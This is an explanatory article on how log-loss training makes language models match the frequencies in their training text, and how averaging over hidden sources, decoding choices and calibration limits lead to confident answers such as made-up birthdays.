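# Why models trained on log loss match probabilities, and how this leads to confident answers that no source supports

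## Predictions, targets and log loss

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every way the text could continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. To make a language model, developers feed a lot of writing to a neural network (a formula with billions of adjustable numbers) and adjust the numbers so that the continuations that actually occurred get higher probabilities. The standard measure of error in this training is log loss, which most papers call cross-entropy. Log loss pushes a model towards matching frequencies. If seven in ten writers continue a passage one way, the model gets the lowest average log loss by giving that continuation a probability of 0.7.

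Language models also produce detailed falsehoods in the same confident tone as their other answers. A model asked for an obscure researcher's birthday may give an exact date that appears in no text about that person. Frequency matching is one of several factors that contribute to such answers. Explaining how requires some terms from probability and information theory, most of them simple.

### Next-token prediction

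Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so they are all above zero and add up to 1. For example, after "The food was", a model could put high probabilities on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020, *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*).

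Researchers call this next-token prediction. The name is slightly misleading because the model outputs the whole list of probabilities rather than a single token. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) objects to the phrase "predict the next best word" because choosing a word from the list is a separate decision, and someone has to pick the rule for making it.

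The target is the output a model is trained to predict for a given example. It is normally the token that came next in the document, but it can also be a probability distribution over tokens. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) examines whether training is faster when the target after a beginning such as "The United" is the proportion of times each token follows it in the whole training collection.

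That proposal makes sense only because the same beginning appears with different continuations. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) contrasts this with textbook image classification, where each picture has a single label. The words "She is excellent at her role as a" may be followed by "doctor" in one document and by "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" in others. None of these documents is wrong, because they are about different women and the eight words don't identify which one.

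Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counted such cases in the Pile, a large public text collection used to train the open Pythia models. One beginning, a scrap of markup for supplementary material in scientific articles, occurs 6.4 million times and is almost always followed by the same token. Another, a fragment of program code that stops where the programmer has to name a variable, occurs 14,151 times, and its next token is about as hard to guess as a random draw from 310 equally likely tokens.

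Most longer beginnings, however, occur only once. Izzo notes that a string of about twenty tokens or more is unlikely to occur twice, and that repeats tend to come from copied passages. A lookup table of the training text would therefore give probability 1 to the only continuation it had recorded. The beginning "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" appears once in the collection, yet the largest Pythia model spread its probability over the next token about as widely as an even draw from 470 tokens. Aboulalaâ explains that networks give similar internal representations to beginnings that have similar continuations, so what follows one beginning also affects predictions after similar ones. The model therefore learns from conflicting targets across many similar texts, which makes exact repetition less important.

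### Log loss, entropy and divergence

The log loss of a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when the base is 2. Developers adjust the network to lower the average log loss over all the predictions in the training data.

Suppose only "doctor" and "lawyer" can follow, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the document continues with "doctor", the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.357 nats. If it continues with "lawyer", the loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.204 nats. The table compares this prediction with three others, and its last column gives the average loss over a collection in which "doctor" follows 70% of the time.

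| Prediction (doctor / lawyer) | Loss if "doctor" follows | Loss if "lawyer" follows | Average loss at 70% "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The prediction of 0.9 has a lower loss in most cases but a higher loss on average, because its loss is so large on the occasions when it is wrong. Complete certainty gives an infinite loss if "lawyer" ever occurs. The prediction that equals the actual frequencies has the lowest average loss of the four, and Saunshi and colleagues cite as well known that, under log loss, any other prediction has a higher average loss.

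Even that prediction has an average loss of 0.611. The remainder comes from the data: nobody who sees only those eight words can do better. Information theorists call this floor the entropy of the distribution. For a distribution $P$ over outcomes $x$ it is

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\,\log P(x)$$

Entropy is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Raising $e$ to the entropy in nats gives the number of equally likely options that would be just as hard to guess. The variable name in Izzo's code fragment has an entropy of 5.74 nats, which gives the earlier comparison with 310 tokens.

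What a forecaster loses on top of the entropy, by using the wrong probabilities, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true distribution is $P$ and the prediction is $Q$, it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

For the 0.9 / 0.1 prediction, the divergence is 0.154 nats, the difference between 0.765 and 0.611. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $P$ and $Q$ are the same. Swapping the two distributions changes the value, here to 0.116, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

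The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) explain entropy and divergence through data compression. An ideal code for a source uses few bits for common messages and many for rare ones, and the entropy in bits is its average message length. The divergence is the average number of extra bits per message needed when the code was designed for a different source.

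Average log loss therefore equals entropy plus divergence. The entropy depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence, which means moving the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data.

As the infinite entry in the table implies, a language model that gave zero probability to anything in its training text would have infinite loss. Cotterell and colleagues point out that a trained model therefore puts some probability on every string, including gibberish. Aboulalaâ uses this spreading, together with the fact that no term in the loss refers to truth, to explain why models produce falsehoods. That account is slightly incomplete, because log loss also discourages the spreading indirectly. It has no separate penalty for probability given to strings that never occur, but probabilities sum to 1, so giving probability to those strings leaves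 less for the ones that do occur, which raises the loss. The spreading explains why a model has some chance of producing a false sentence, but it doesn't explain why that chance is sometimes large.

### From probabilities to a full answer

A model predicts one token at a time, so a program has to run it repeatedly to generate an answer. The program runs the model on the user's question, picks a token from the resulting distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It continues until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the log loss of a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. Training on single tokens therefore amounts to training on whole texts.

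*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes a difference between training and generation. In training, the model always gets the real document up to the current position, even if it predicted earlier tokens poorly. In generation, every token the program picks, good or bad, becomes part of the input for the next one.

The rule for picking a token can take several forms. Sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, so "doctor" at 0.7 is drawn about seven times in ten. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a strip of paper on which each token takes up a length equal to its probability. Sampling produces each text with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. The drawback is that it sometimes draws from the long tail of implausible tokens. If these tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly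 contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. Many systems therefore cut off the tail before drawing, for instance by keeping only the most probable tokens that together make up 90 or 95% of the total.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. In the example it would output "doctor" every time, and the 0.3 for "lawyer" would not show in the text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, observes that taking the most likely token at each step does not guarantee the most likely answer overall. Suppose a model starts with A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that two endings are equally likely after A but only one is possible after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and reaches an answer with probability 0.3, although the answer that starts with B has probability 0.4.

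Temperature is a setting $T$ that reshapes the distribution before a draw. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$ the pair 0.7 and 0.3 becomes roughly 0.84 and 0.16, and at $T = 2$ it becomes roughly 0.60 and 0.40. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. A low temperature makes the sampled answers more consistent, but it leaves the network's own probabilities the same and adds no information about which woman the sentence describes.

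### Base models, post-training and calibration

A base model is a network trained only to predict text. It continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, in which they train it to imitate chosen answers or use reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning scores the model's outputs and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Imitation still uses log loss, but reinforcement learning has a different objective, so the argument that training pulls probabilities towards frequencies applies most directly to base models.

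One way to check whether log loss pulls a model's predictions toward the true probabilities is to measure calibration, the agreement between probabilities and results. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster can be calibrated without being well informed. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are of little use because they don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

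The doctor example shows why log loss favours calibration. If a model gives 0.7 to answers that are right only 60% of the time, its average loss on a two-way question is 0.696 nats. Lowering the 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that training on log loss should achieve such easy reductions, provided the network can learn the correction.

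Log loss directly calibrates a model's probability that a token comes next in the document. Aboulalaâ stresses that this differs from the probability that a statement is true. If writers often repeat a mistake, a model with accurate token frequencies will give that mistake a high probability. To measure calibration on whole answers, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris") and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first. The good calibration of base models is the more surprising result, because nothing in their training refers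 to the meaning of an answer.

### Fabricated answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Each of these replies is a fabricated answer, more commonly called a hallucination. It is a plausible, specific and false statement that the model had no adequate grounds to make. The last condition excludes errors such as popular misconceptions repeated from the training text, because the model has a source for them, however bad. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly, for any plausible falsehood, but they note that others reserve it for output with no basis in the training data or the prompt.

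Kalai and colleagues show that a model can be expected to produce errors even if its training text contains none. A program could avoid errors by reprinting random documents from an error-free collection, or by answering "I don't know" to everything. A language model trained on the same collection is rewarded only for giving high probability to what the documents contain. Even if each document gives a person's date correctly and without hedging, the model can answer a question about one of those people with a definite date that appears in none of the documents about that person.

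## Why the best prediction is the average of the targets

When the same input has different targets in different documents, log loss depends on those targets only through their average. The prediction with the lowest loss is that average, even if it isn't the target in any document.

Take one input that occurs many times in the training data. A share $w_1$ of the occurrences have the target $t_1$, a share $w_2$ have the target $t_2$, and so on. Each target is a probability distribution over the possible outputs $x$. A definite answer counts as a distribution with probability 1 on that answer. The log loss of a prediction $q$ against one target $t$ is

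$$L(t,q) = -\sum_x t(x)\,\log q(x)$$

The target's probabilities only multiply the logarithms, so the loss is linear in the target. Averaging it over all the targets gives

$$\sum_i w_i\,L(t_i,q) = -\sum_x \Big(\sum_i w_i\,t_i(x)\Big)\log q(x) = L(m,q)$$

where $m = \sum_i w_i t_i$ is the average target. The individual targets have dropped out. Two collections with the same average target give every prediction the same loss, however different their documents are.

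The second step finds the best $q$. Log loss equals entropy plus divergence, so

$$L(m,q) = H(m) + D(m\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(m)$ doesn't depend on the prediction. To see that the divergence is never negative, use the fact that $\ln u \le u - 1$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Putting $u = q(x)/m(x)$ and summing over the outputs that $m$ gives some probability,

$$-D(m\,\|\,q) = \sum_x m(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{m(x)} \le \sum_x \big(q(x) - m(x)\big) \le 0$$

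Both inequalities become equalities only if $q(x) = m(x)$ for every output $x$, so the average target is the only best prediction. Saunshi and colleagues state that, for language models, this result holds separately for every beginning that can occur in the text. The loss does not constrain predictions for beginnings that never occur.

Suppose 70% of the targets give "A" a probability of 1 and the other 30% give "B" a probability of 1. The average target is 0.7 for "A" and 0.3 for "B", so the losses are the same as in the "doctor" and "lawyer" example, with a minimum $H(m)$ of 0.611 nats. The best prediction is uncertain even though every target is certain.

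### Where the unavoidable loss comes from

The 0.611 nats can arise in different ways. The loss of the average target $m$ against any single target $t_i$ is $H(t_i) + D(t_i\,\|\,m)$. Averaging over the targets again gives $H(m)$, so

$$H(m) = \sum_i w_i\,H(t_i) + \sum_i w_i\,D(t_i\,\|\,m)$$

The first sum is the average entropy of the targets, which is the loss that would remain for a forecaster who knew which target applied. The second sum is the mutual information between the target's identity and the output, which is how much knowing the target tells you about the output. A forecaster who sees only the input can't avoid this additional loss.

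The table shows three collections that have the same average target.

| Targets in the collection | Average entropy of the targets | Information in the target's identity | Unavoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% certain of A, 30% certain of B | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 75% give A a probability of 0.9, 25% give it 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.286 | 0.611 |
| All give A a probability of 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |

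A well-trained model predicts 0.7 / 0.3 in all three cases. The documents flatly disagree in the first collection and all express the same doubt in the last, but you can't tell these cases apart from the prediction or the loss. The cases differ in how much the loss could fall with more context. If the input had included whatever determined the target, the loss could have fallen to zero in the first collection but would have stayed the same in the last.

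### Other losses

Squared error leads to the same prediction. When the targets and the prediction $q$ are written as lists of probabilities, the average squared distance from $q$ to the targets equals the average squared distance from $m$, the average of the targets, to the targets, plus the squared distance from $q$ to $m$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero at $q = m$, so the error is smallest there.

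If we count errors instead, the best policy is to give the most common answer every time. Someone who always answers A is wrong in 30% of cases, while someone who answers A only 70% of the time is wrong in 42%. The next table compares the measures. Its third column is the Brier score, the squared distance between the prediction and a distribution with probability 1 on what happened. The last column is the error rate when the answer is drawn at random from the prediction.

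| Prediction (A / B) | Log loss | Brier score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1 / 0 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The best prediction also depends on what the model has to output. Suppose the target is 10 in 70% of cases and 20 in the rest, and the model must output one number. Squared error is lowest at the mean, 13, which is never the right answer, while absolute error is lowest at the median, 10. If the model outputs probabilities instead, log loss is lowest when it gives 10 a probability of 0.7 and 20 a probability of 0.3. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) identifies all the losses for single numbers that make the mean the best forecast. They are called Bregman functions, and squared error is one of them.

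Statisticians studied rules for scoring probabilities long before neural language models existed. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe in, and strictly proper if every other report gets a worse expected score. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) traces the idea to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952, and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. The Brier score takes its name from Brier's paper, and the use of log loss to score forecasts goes back to Good's. In 1956, McCarthy gave a general description of proper rules for finite sets of outcomes, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The forecasting site Metaculus still scores human forecasters with the logarithmic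 score, and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

*Proper local scoring rules* (2011) explains that every proper scoring rule has its own version of entropy and divergence. The expected score is always linear in the true distribution, so the best prediction would still be the average of the targets if the Brier score, or any other strictly proper rule, replaced log loss.

Log loss depends only on the probability of the outcome that occurred. With more than two possible outcomes, it is essentially the only proper scoring rule with this property, a result that *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) credits to Bernardo in 1979. This is convenient for language models because log loss for a whole document needs only the probability of that document, whereas a Brier score would also involve the probability of every other document the model could have produced. The drawback is that log loss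 has no upper limit. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) cites an old criticism that small changes to a predicted distribution can change the score a great deal, which happens when the probability of the actual outcome is close to zero.

### When the model cannot reach the average

The proof assumes that a model can predict any distribution for each input. A real network reaches the average target only if it has enough data to estimate the frequencies, enough flexibility to represent them, and a training procedure that finds the right settings. Saunshi and colleagues say that in practice no model meets all these conditions exactly.

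A simple failure occurs when a model can't tell inputs apart. Its best prediction is then the average of the targets over all the inputs that look the same to it. Kalai and colleagues use the example of the trigram model, a standard method of the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. Consider "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and the same sentence with "He" and "his". After "out of", a trigram model has the same input in both cases, so it must make the same prediction. If the sentences are equally common, its best prediction is half "her" and half "his", and sampling from that gives the wrong pronoun half the time. The first word of the sentence determines the pronoun, but it isn't part of the model's input, so the model still has a loss of 0.693 nats on the pronoun.

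Large networks have a milder limit. They compute the scores for all the tokens from one list of numbers, which is usually much shorter than the vocabulary. Each token also has its own list of the same length, and its score comes from combining the two lists. Saunshi and colleagues prove that the best such model is only guaranteed to get certain averages right. If you average the tokens' lists, weighting each by its token's probability, the model's probabilities give the same result as the true ones, but individual probabilities can still be wrong.

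Other restrictions can lead to a prediction that isn't the average target for any natural group of inputs. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. Half of the cases are "no", with an input spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are "yes", with an input spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1, the true probability of "yes" is exactly one half. The fitted curve rises through this region, so it equals one half at a single point and is wrong everywhere else there. This curve has the lowest log loss logistic regression can reach, but it is badly calibrated. A flat forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

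### Calibration without a perfect model

Good calibration requires much less than predicting the average target for every input. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated exactly when relabelling its forecasts, such as replacing every 0.7 with 0.6, cannot lower its loss. If the events given 0.7 happen only 60% of the time, this replacement lowers any strictly proper loss, as with log loss in the doctor example. If they happen 70% of the time, no replacement for 0.7 lowers the loss.

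Neural networks can't carry out every possible relabelling, so the same paper also covers gentle adjustments, which change gradually as the forecast changes. For log loss on yes-or-no questions, these adjustments act on the log-odds of the forecast. The paper measures calibration by the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average that any gradually changing function of the forecast can give when each forecast's error is multiplied by the function's value. Twice the square of this error is at most the amount by which the best gentle adjustment could reduce the loss. For example, if no gentle adjustment could reduce the loss by more than 0.005 nats, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.05.

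This differs from a local optimum in the network's weights, where small changes to the weights no longer help. Logistic regression can reach its lowest possible loss and still be improved by a gentle adjustment to its forecast, because the adjusted forecast is no longer a logistic regression. A deep network can usually represent such adjustments with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect training to find them, although they call this part of the argument informal. The improvement also has to show up on new data. Earlier image classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly, which left their loss on new images far from optimal, and they were poorly calibrated. Language models typically see most of their text once, so their training loss is close to their loss on new text.

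Kalai and colleagues reach a weaker conclusion with a single derivative. They take all the answers to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1. At $s = 1$, the slope of the log loss equals in size the gap between the total probability the model gives these answers and their share of the data. If there is a gap, some small change in $s$ lowers the loss. A model can close this gap without learning much, since one that gives every possible text the same probability has no gap.

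Nakkiran and colleagues extended the result about relabelling to whole answers. They proved that a model's confidence in its most likely answer is calibrated exactly when no rule such as "at 70% confidence, make all wordings of that answer less likely" would lower its log loss. To apply such a rule, the model needs an internal estimate of its eventual answer before it writes the first word. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by training small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers to school maths problems. Where the add-on predicted this well, the model tended to be well calibrated. The add-on predicted poorly when the model wrote out its reasoning first, which fits the poor calibration of base models in that setting. The base models' most common answer to these problems was nearly always right,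 but its share of the samples was often much lower than its accuracy.

### Do trained networks match frequencies?

Calibration is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show whether a model reproduces the frequencies for any particular input. A more direct test is to train a model on known contradictions. Krestnikov (2026) did this with 5,000 maths problems in a single-author preprint, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. Each problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the model's probability for the correct solution, divided by its total probability for that solution and every wrong one the error-generating program could have written. A model that exactly matched the training frequencies would score 50%.

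In one version of the data, each wrong solution contained a random error. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. The table shows scores averaged over four training runs. The last column covers only problems whose correct and false solutions are the same length.

| Parameters | Random errors | One false rule | One false rule, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
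| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

With one false rule, the models came close to matching. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from the false solutions being about half a token shorter on average. Shorter texts tend to get more probability because their probability is a product of fewer factors.

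Small models score very low on random errors, and much of the shortfall probably comes from the probability they give to errors that weren't in the training text, rather than from a preference for falsehood. The program could have made about twelve different errors per problem, but the training text contained only one of them. Any probability a model gives to the others counts against the correct solution. Krestnikov estimated the size of this effect by training models on similar problems without any errors. The correct solution got 99.7% of the probability at 86 million parameters, but only 64.1% at 3.5 million, where the rest went to solutions that never occurred.

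The leak can't explain the 59.0%, since it pushes the score down. At that size, the models gave correct solutions about nine percentage points more than their frequency. Many earlier experiments compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which makes the effect look larger. The same models scored 77.6% on that comparison. A model that can't predict which error a problem received splits the half of its probability that goes to wrong answers among several candidates, so the correct answer is easily more probable than any one of them. In an earlier version of the preprint, Krestnikov had concluded from such comparisons that models favor truth because it is easier to compress, but he withdrew that claim after measuring the full set of errors.

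The models' scores also fell as random errors became more frequent, but stayed well above the matching level. With one, two and four random errors per problem, exact matching would give 50%, 33.3% and 20%. The 86-million-parameter models scored 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1% on a slightly broader set of problems.

Krestnikov repeated the main comparison with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on problems that were not in the training text. Correct solutions scored 54.5 to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7% against one false rule. In another version, a digit in the problem determined which of about ten errors the training text contained. The models could learn this pattern, and their scores fell to between 43.1 and 44.7%. The models may assign extra probability to predictable errors, or they may have learned the correct arithmetic less well, but the experiment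 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Frequency matching is therefore a reasonable first approximation for these networks. Where leakage is small, scores were within about ten points of the frequency-matching prediction when each problem had one wrong solution, but the gap reached 16 points when each had four. The match was closest for the single false rule in the main experiments, although the score for the correct solution was 55.6% with one differently built rule. These results come from artificial maths text and models far smaller than commercial ones, but they still give little reason to expect log loss to filter out a mistake that many documents repeat consistently.

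### Long generations

A model can match real text closely, token by token, and still write long texts that are unlike it. Suppose a model is perfect except that at each token it has a 0.001 probability of switching to gibberish for the rest of the text. On real text, this flaw raises its log loss by only 0.001 nats per token, because it takes just a thousandth of the probability away from real continuations. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens, it has a 63% chance of switching at some point. Log loss barely reflects this problem because training never runs the model on its own gibberish.

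Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, put this in general terms. Let $\varepsilon$ be a model's average divergence per token from real text, and take any property of a text that lies between 0 and $B$. Over texts of $n$ tokens, the average of this property in the model's writing can differ from its average in real text by as much as

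$$B\sqrt{2n\varepsilon}$$

For the imaginary model, $n\varepsilon$ is about 1, so the limit is larger than $B$ and rules out nothing. The paper applies the same reasoning to entropy and shows that this weakness reflects the true worst case, so a better proof could not remove it.

It also happens in practice. Braverman and colleagues compared models' log loss on human text with the entropy of the text the models generated, which should be about equal for an accurate model. They expressed both as the equivalent number of equally likely words. For OpenAI's GPT-2, the figure was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own text, where its uncertainty rose as it generated more words.

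Larger models have not solved the problem. Cao, Valiant and Liang (*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, 2025) tested base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, largely from the Qwen, Llama and Pythia families. Each model continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly from start to end, but entropy in the models' own text kept rising. This mismatch barely shrank with model size for Wikipedia passages and stories, and shrank moderately for code.

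Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words are responsible. In their simplified account, a model goes off course when it produces a token it saw only once in training. If the $i$-th most common token has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of producing such a token after training on $N$ tokens falls in proportion to $N^{1/\alpha - 1}$. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so the exponent of $N$ is about −1/3. For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the exponent is close to zero, because more text keeps bringing in new rare words. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the mismatch tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The predicted exponents are close to the measured ones, but this is weak evidence for the explanation because it comes from only three collections of text.

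Lowering a model's temperature and training it to follow instructions both reduce the entropy of its output. In these tests, both also made log loss on human text worse. They make long answers more coherent by moving the model away from the frequencies it learned, which makes rare but legitimate continuations less likely.

Braverman and colleagues prove that raising the probability of every complete text to a suitable common power, and then rescaling, would in principle correct the entropy without increasing log loss. Ordinary temperature is easy to compute because it applies the power to one token at a time. Applying it to complete texts requires a sum over all possible texts, and there are far too many to compute. Cao and colleagues found a procedure that avoids this sum, but it needs a separate predictor of future entropy for every step and every candidate token. Ahmed and Singh (2026),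 in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, offer an approximation that needs less computation. It adjusts each candidate token's probability by how uncertain the text after it would be, over a limited number of tokens. They set the strength of the adjustment by minimising log loss on held-out text or on the output of a larger model. In their tests, the method gave more varied writing, more faithful summaries and better maths results than the usual ways of cutting off unlikely tokens.

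## Hidden variables and the mixture of sources

Targets for the same input usually differ because something outside the input shaped them. A hidden variable, written $z$, stands for whatever shaped the target but isn't in the model's input, such as who is writing, which person the text is about, or which of several possible facts is true. Each setting of $z$ is a source with its own target distribution. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, the average target is then

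$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

The factor $p(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability of output $y$ under source $z$ given input $x$, which is what a forecaster who knew both $x$ and $z$ would predict. The factor $p(z\mid x)$ is the source's weight, its share of all the cases that look like $x$. An author who wrote half the documents in a collection can still have a tiny weight for a particular input if that author rarely writes text like it.

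A distribution of this form is a mixture. The formula is a basic rule of probability and holds for any hidden variable, so a model can match the mixture without a list of the sources. Predicting the average target gives the lowest log loss, so a model that reaches the minimum outputs this mixture.

### How text changes the weights

Each new token is evidence about the source. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of every source by the probability that the source gave to the token $t$, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

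$$p(z\mid x,t) = \frac{p(z\mid x)\,p(t\mid x,z)}{\sum_{z'} p(z'\mid x)\,p(t\mid x,z')}$$

Suppose two local historians, Hale and Moss, write unsigned articles about a mill fire. Hale believes it happened in 1871 and gives that year in 60% of articles, but uses the official date, 1873, in the other 40%. Moss believes it happened in 1874 and gives that year in 60% of articles, but uses 1873 in the rest. They write the same number of articles and differ slightly in word choice. The table follows one article up to the point where it gives the year. Its middle columns show how likely each historian was to use each listed word where it appears. All other words are equally likely from both.

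| Latest clue | Hale | Moss | Weight of Hale | 1871 | 1873 | 1874 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| "whilst" | 3% | 1% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| "blaze" | 2% | 4% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "millhands" | 4% | 1% | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| "hitherto" | 5% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The odds on Hale go from 1 to 3, 1.5, 6 and then 30, because each clue multiplies them by the ratio of its probabilities under the two hypotheses. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out that, when both hypotheses are fully specified, the logarithm of the combined ratio contains all the information in the data about which one is true. A predictor can therefore keep one running total of the logarithms instead of the individual clues.

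The year is a clue too. If the article gives 1871, the weight on Moss drops to zero because Moss never gives that year. If it gives 1873, the weights stay the same because both historians give that year equally often.

### Averaging alone never leaves the sources

Every term in the mixture is a weight multiplied by a probability, so none is negative. If the mixture gives an output a probability above zero, at least one term must be above zero, so some source could have produced that output. Neither Hale nor Moss gives 1872 any probability, so no weighting of the two does either.

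The same holds for whole texts. Let $y_1,\dots,y_n$ be the tokens of a text. With properly updated weights, the mixture's probability for each token is the probability of the text up to and including that token, divided by the probability of the text before it. When these fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except the probability of the complete text:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x) = \sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x,z)$$

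The right-hand side also describes drawing one source at random according to the starting weights and letting that source write the whole text. Sampling token by token at temperature 1 produces each text with the same probability as this procedure does. Every finished text is therefore one that a single source could have written, even though each token prediction blends the sources.

This depends on updating the weights. Suppose an article gives the year twice and each historian keeps to one date within an article. Once the sampler has drawn 1871, the weight on Moss falls to zero, so 1874 can't follow. A sampler that drew both years independently from the starting mixture would write 1871 and then 1874 in 9% of articles.

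Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) show the effect in a trained network in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of ones and zeros. Each sequence came from an imaginary coin with its own bias, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Before any flips, the best prediction is a 0.5 probability of a one. But the share of ones varied between the sequences that the trained model generated, and these shares were spread across the whole range from 0 to 1, much like the biases of the training coins. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, the shares closely followed the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the coin's bias after those flips.

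The proof has two practical limits. A real network only approximates the mixture, and it gives some probability to strings that no source would produce. The guarantee is also weak when the sources are broad. If one source gives every string at least a tiny probability, no output has zero probability under all of them.

### Four meanings of "unsupported"

The claim that no source supports an answer can mean four different things, and each has a different cause.

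| Meaning | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted distribution equals no source's distribution | Averaging sources that differ | 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.30 for the year of the fire |
| The top answer is no source's top answer | Picking the likeliest answer from the average | 1873 when the historians have equal weights |
| The output has zero probability under every source | Predicting parts separately, averaging numbers, or network error | 1872 |
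| Only someone who knew $z$ could be this confident | Stating one possible answer as a fact | An exact birthday for someone whose birthday the model hasn't learned |

Averaging alone can produce a distribution that matches no source. If two sources differ, any mixture that gives weight to both will match neither.

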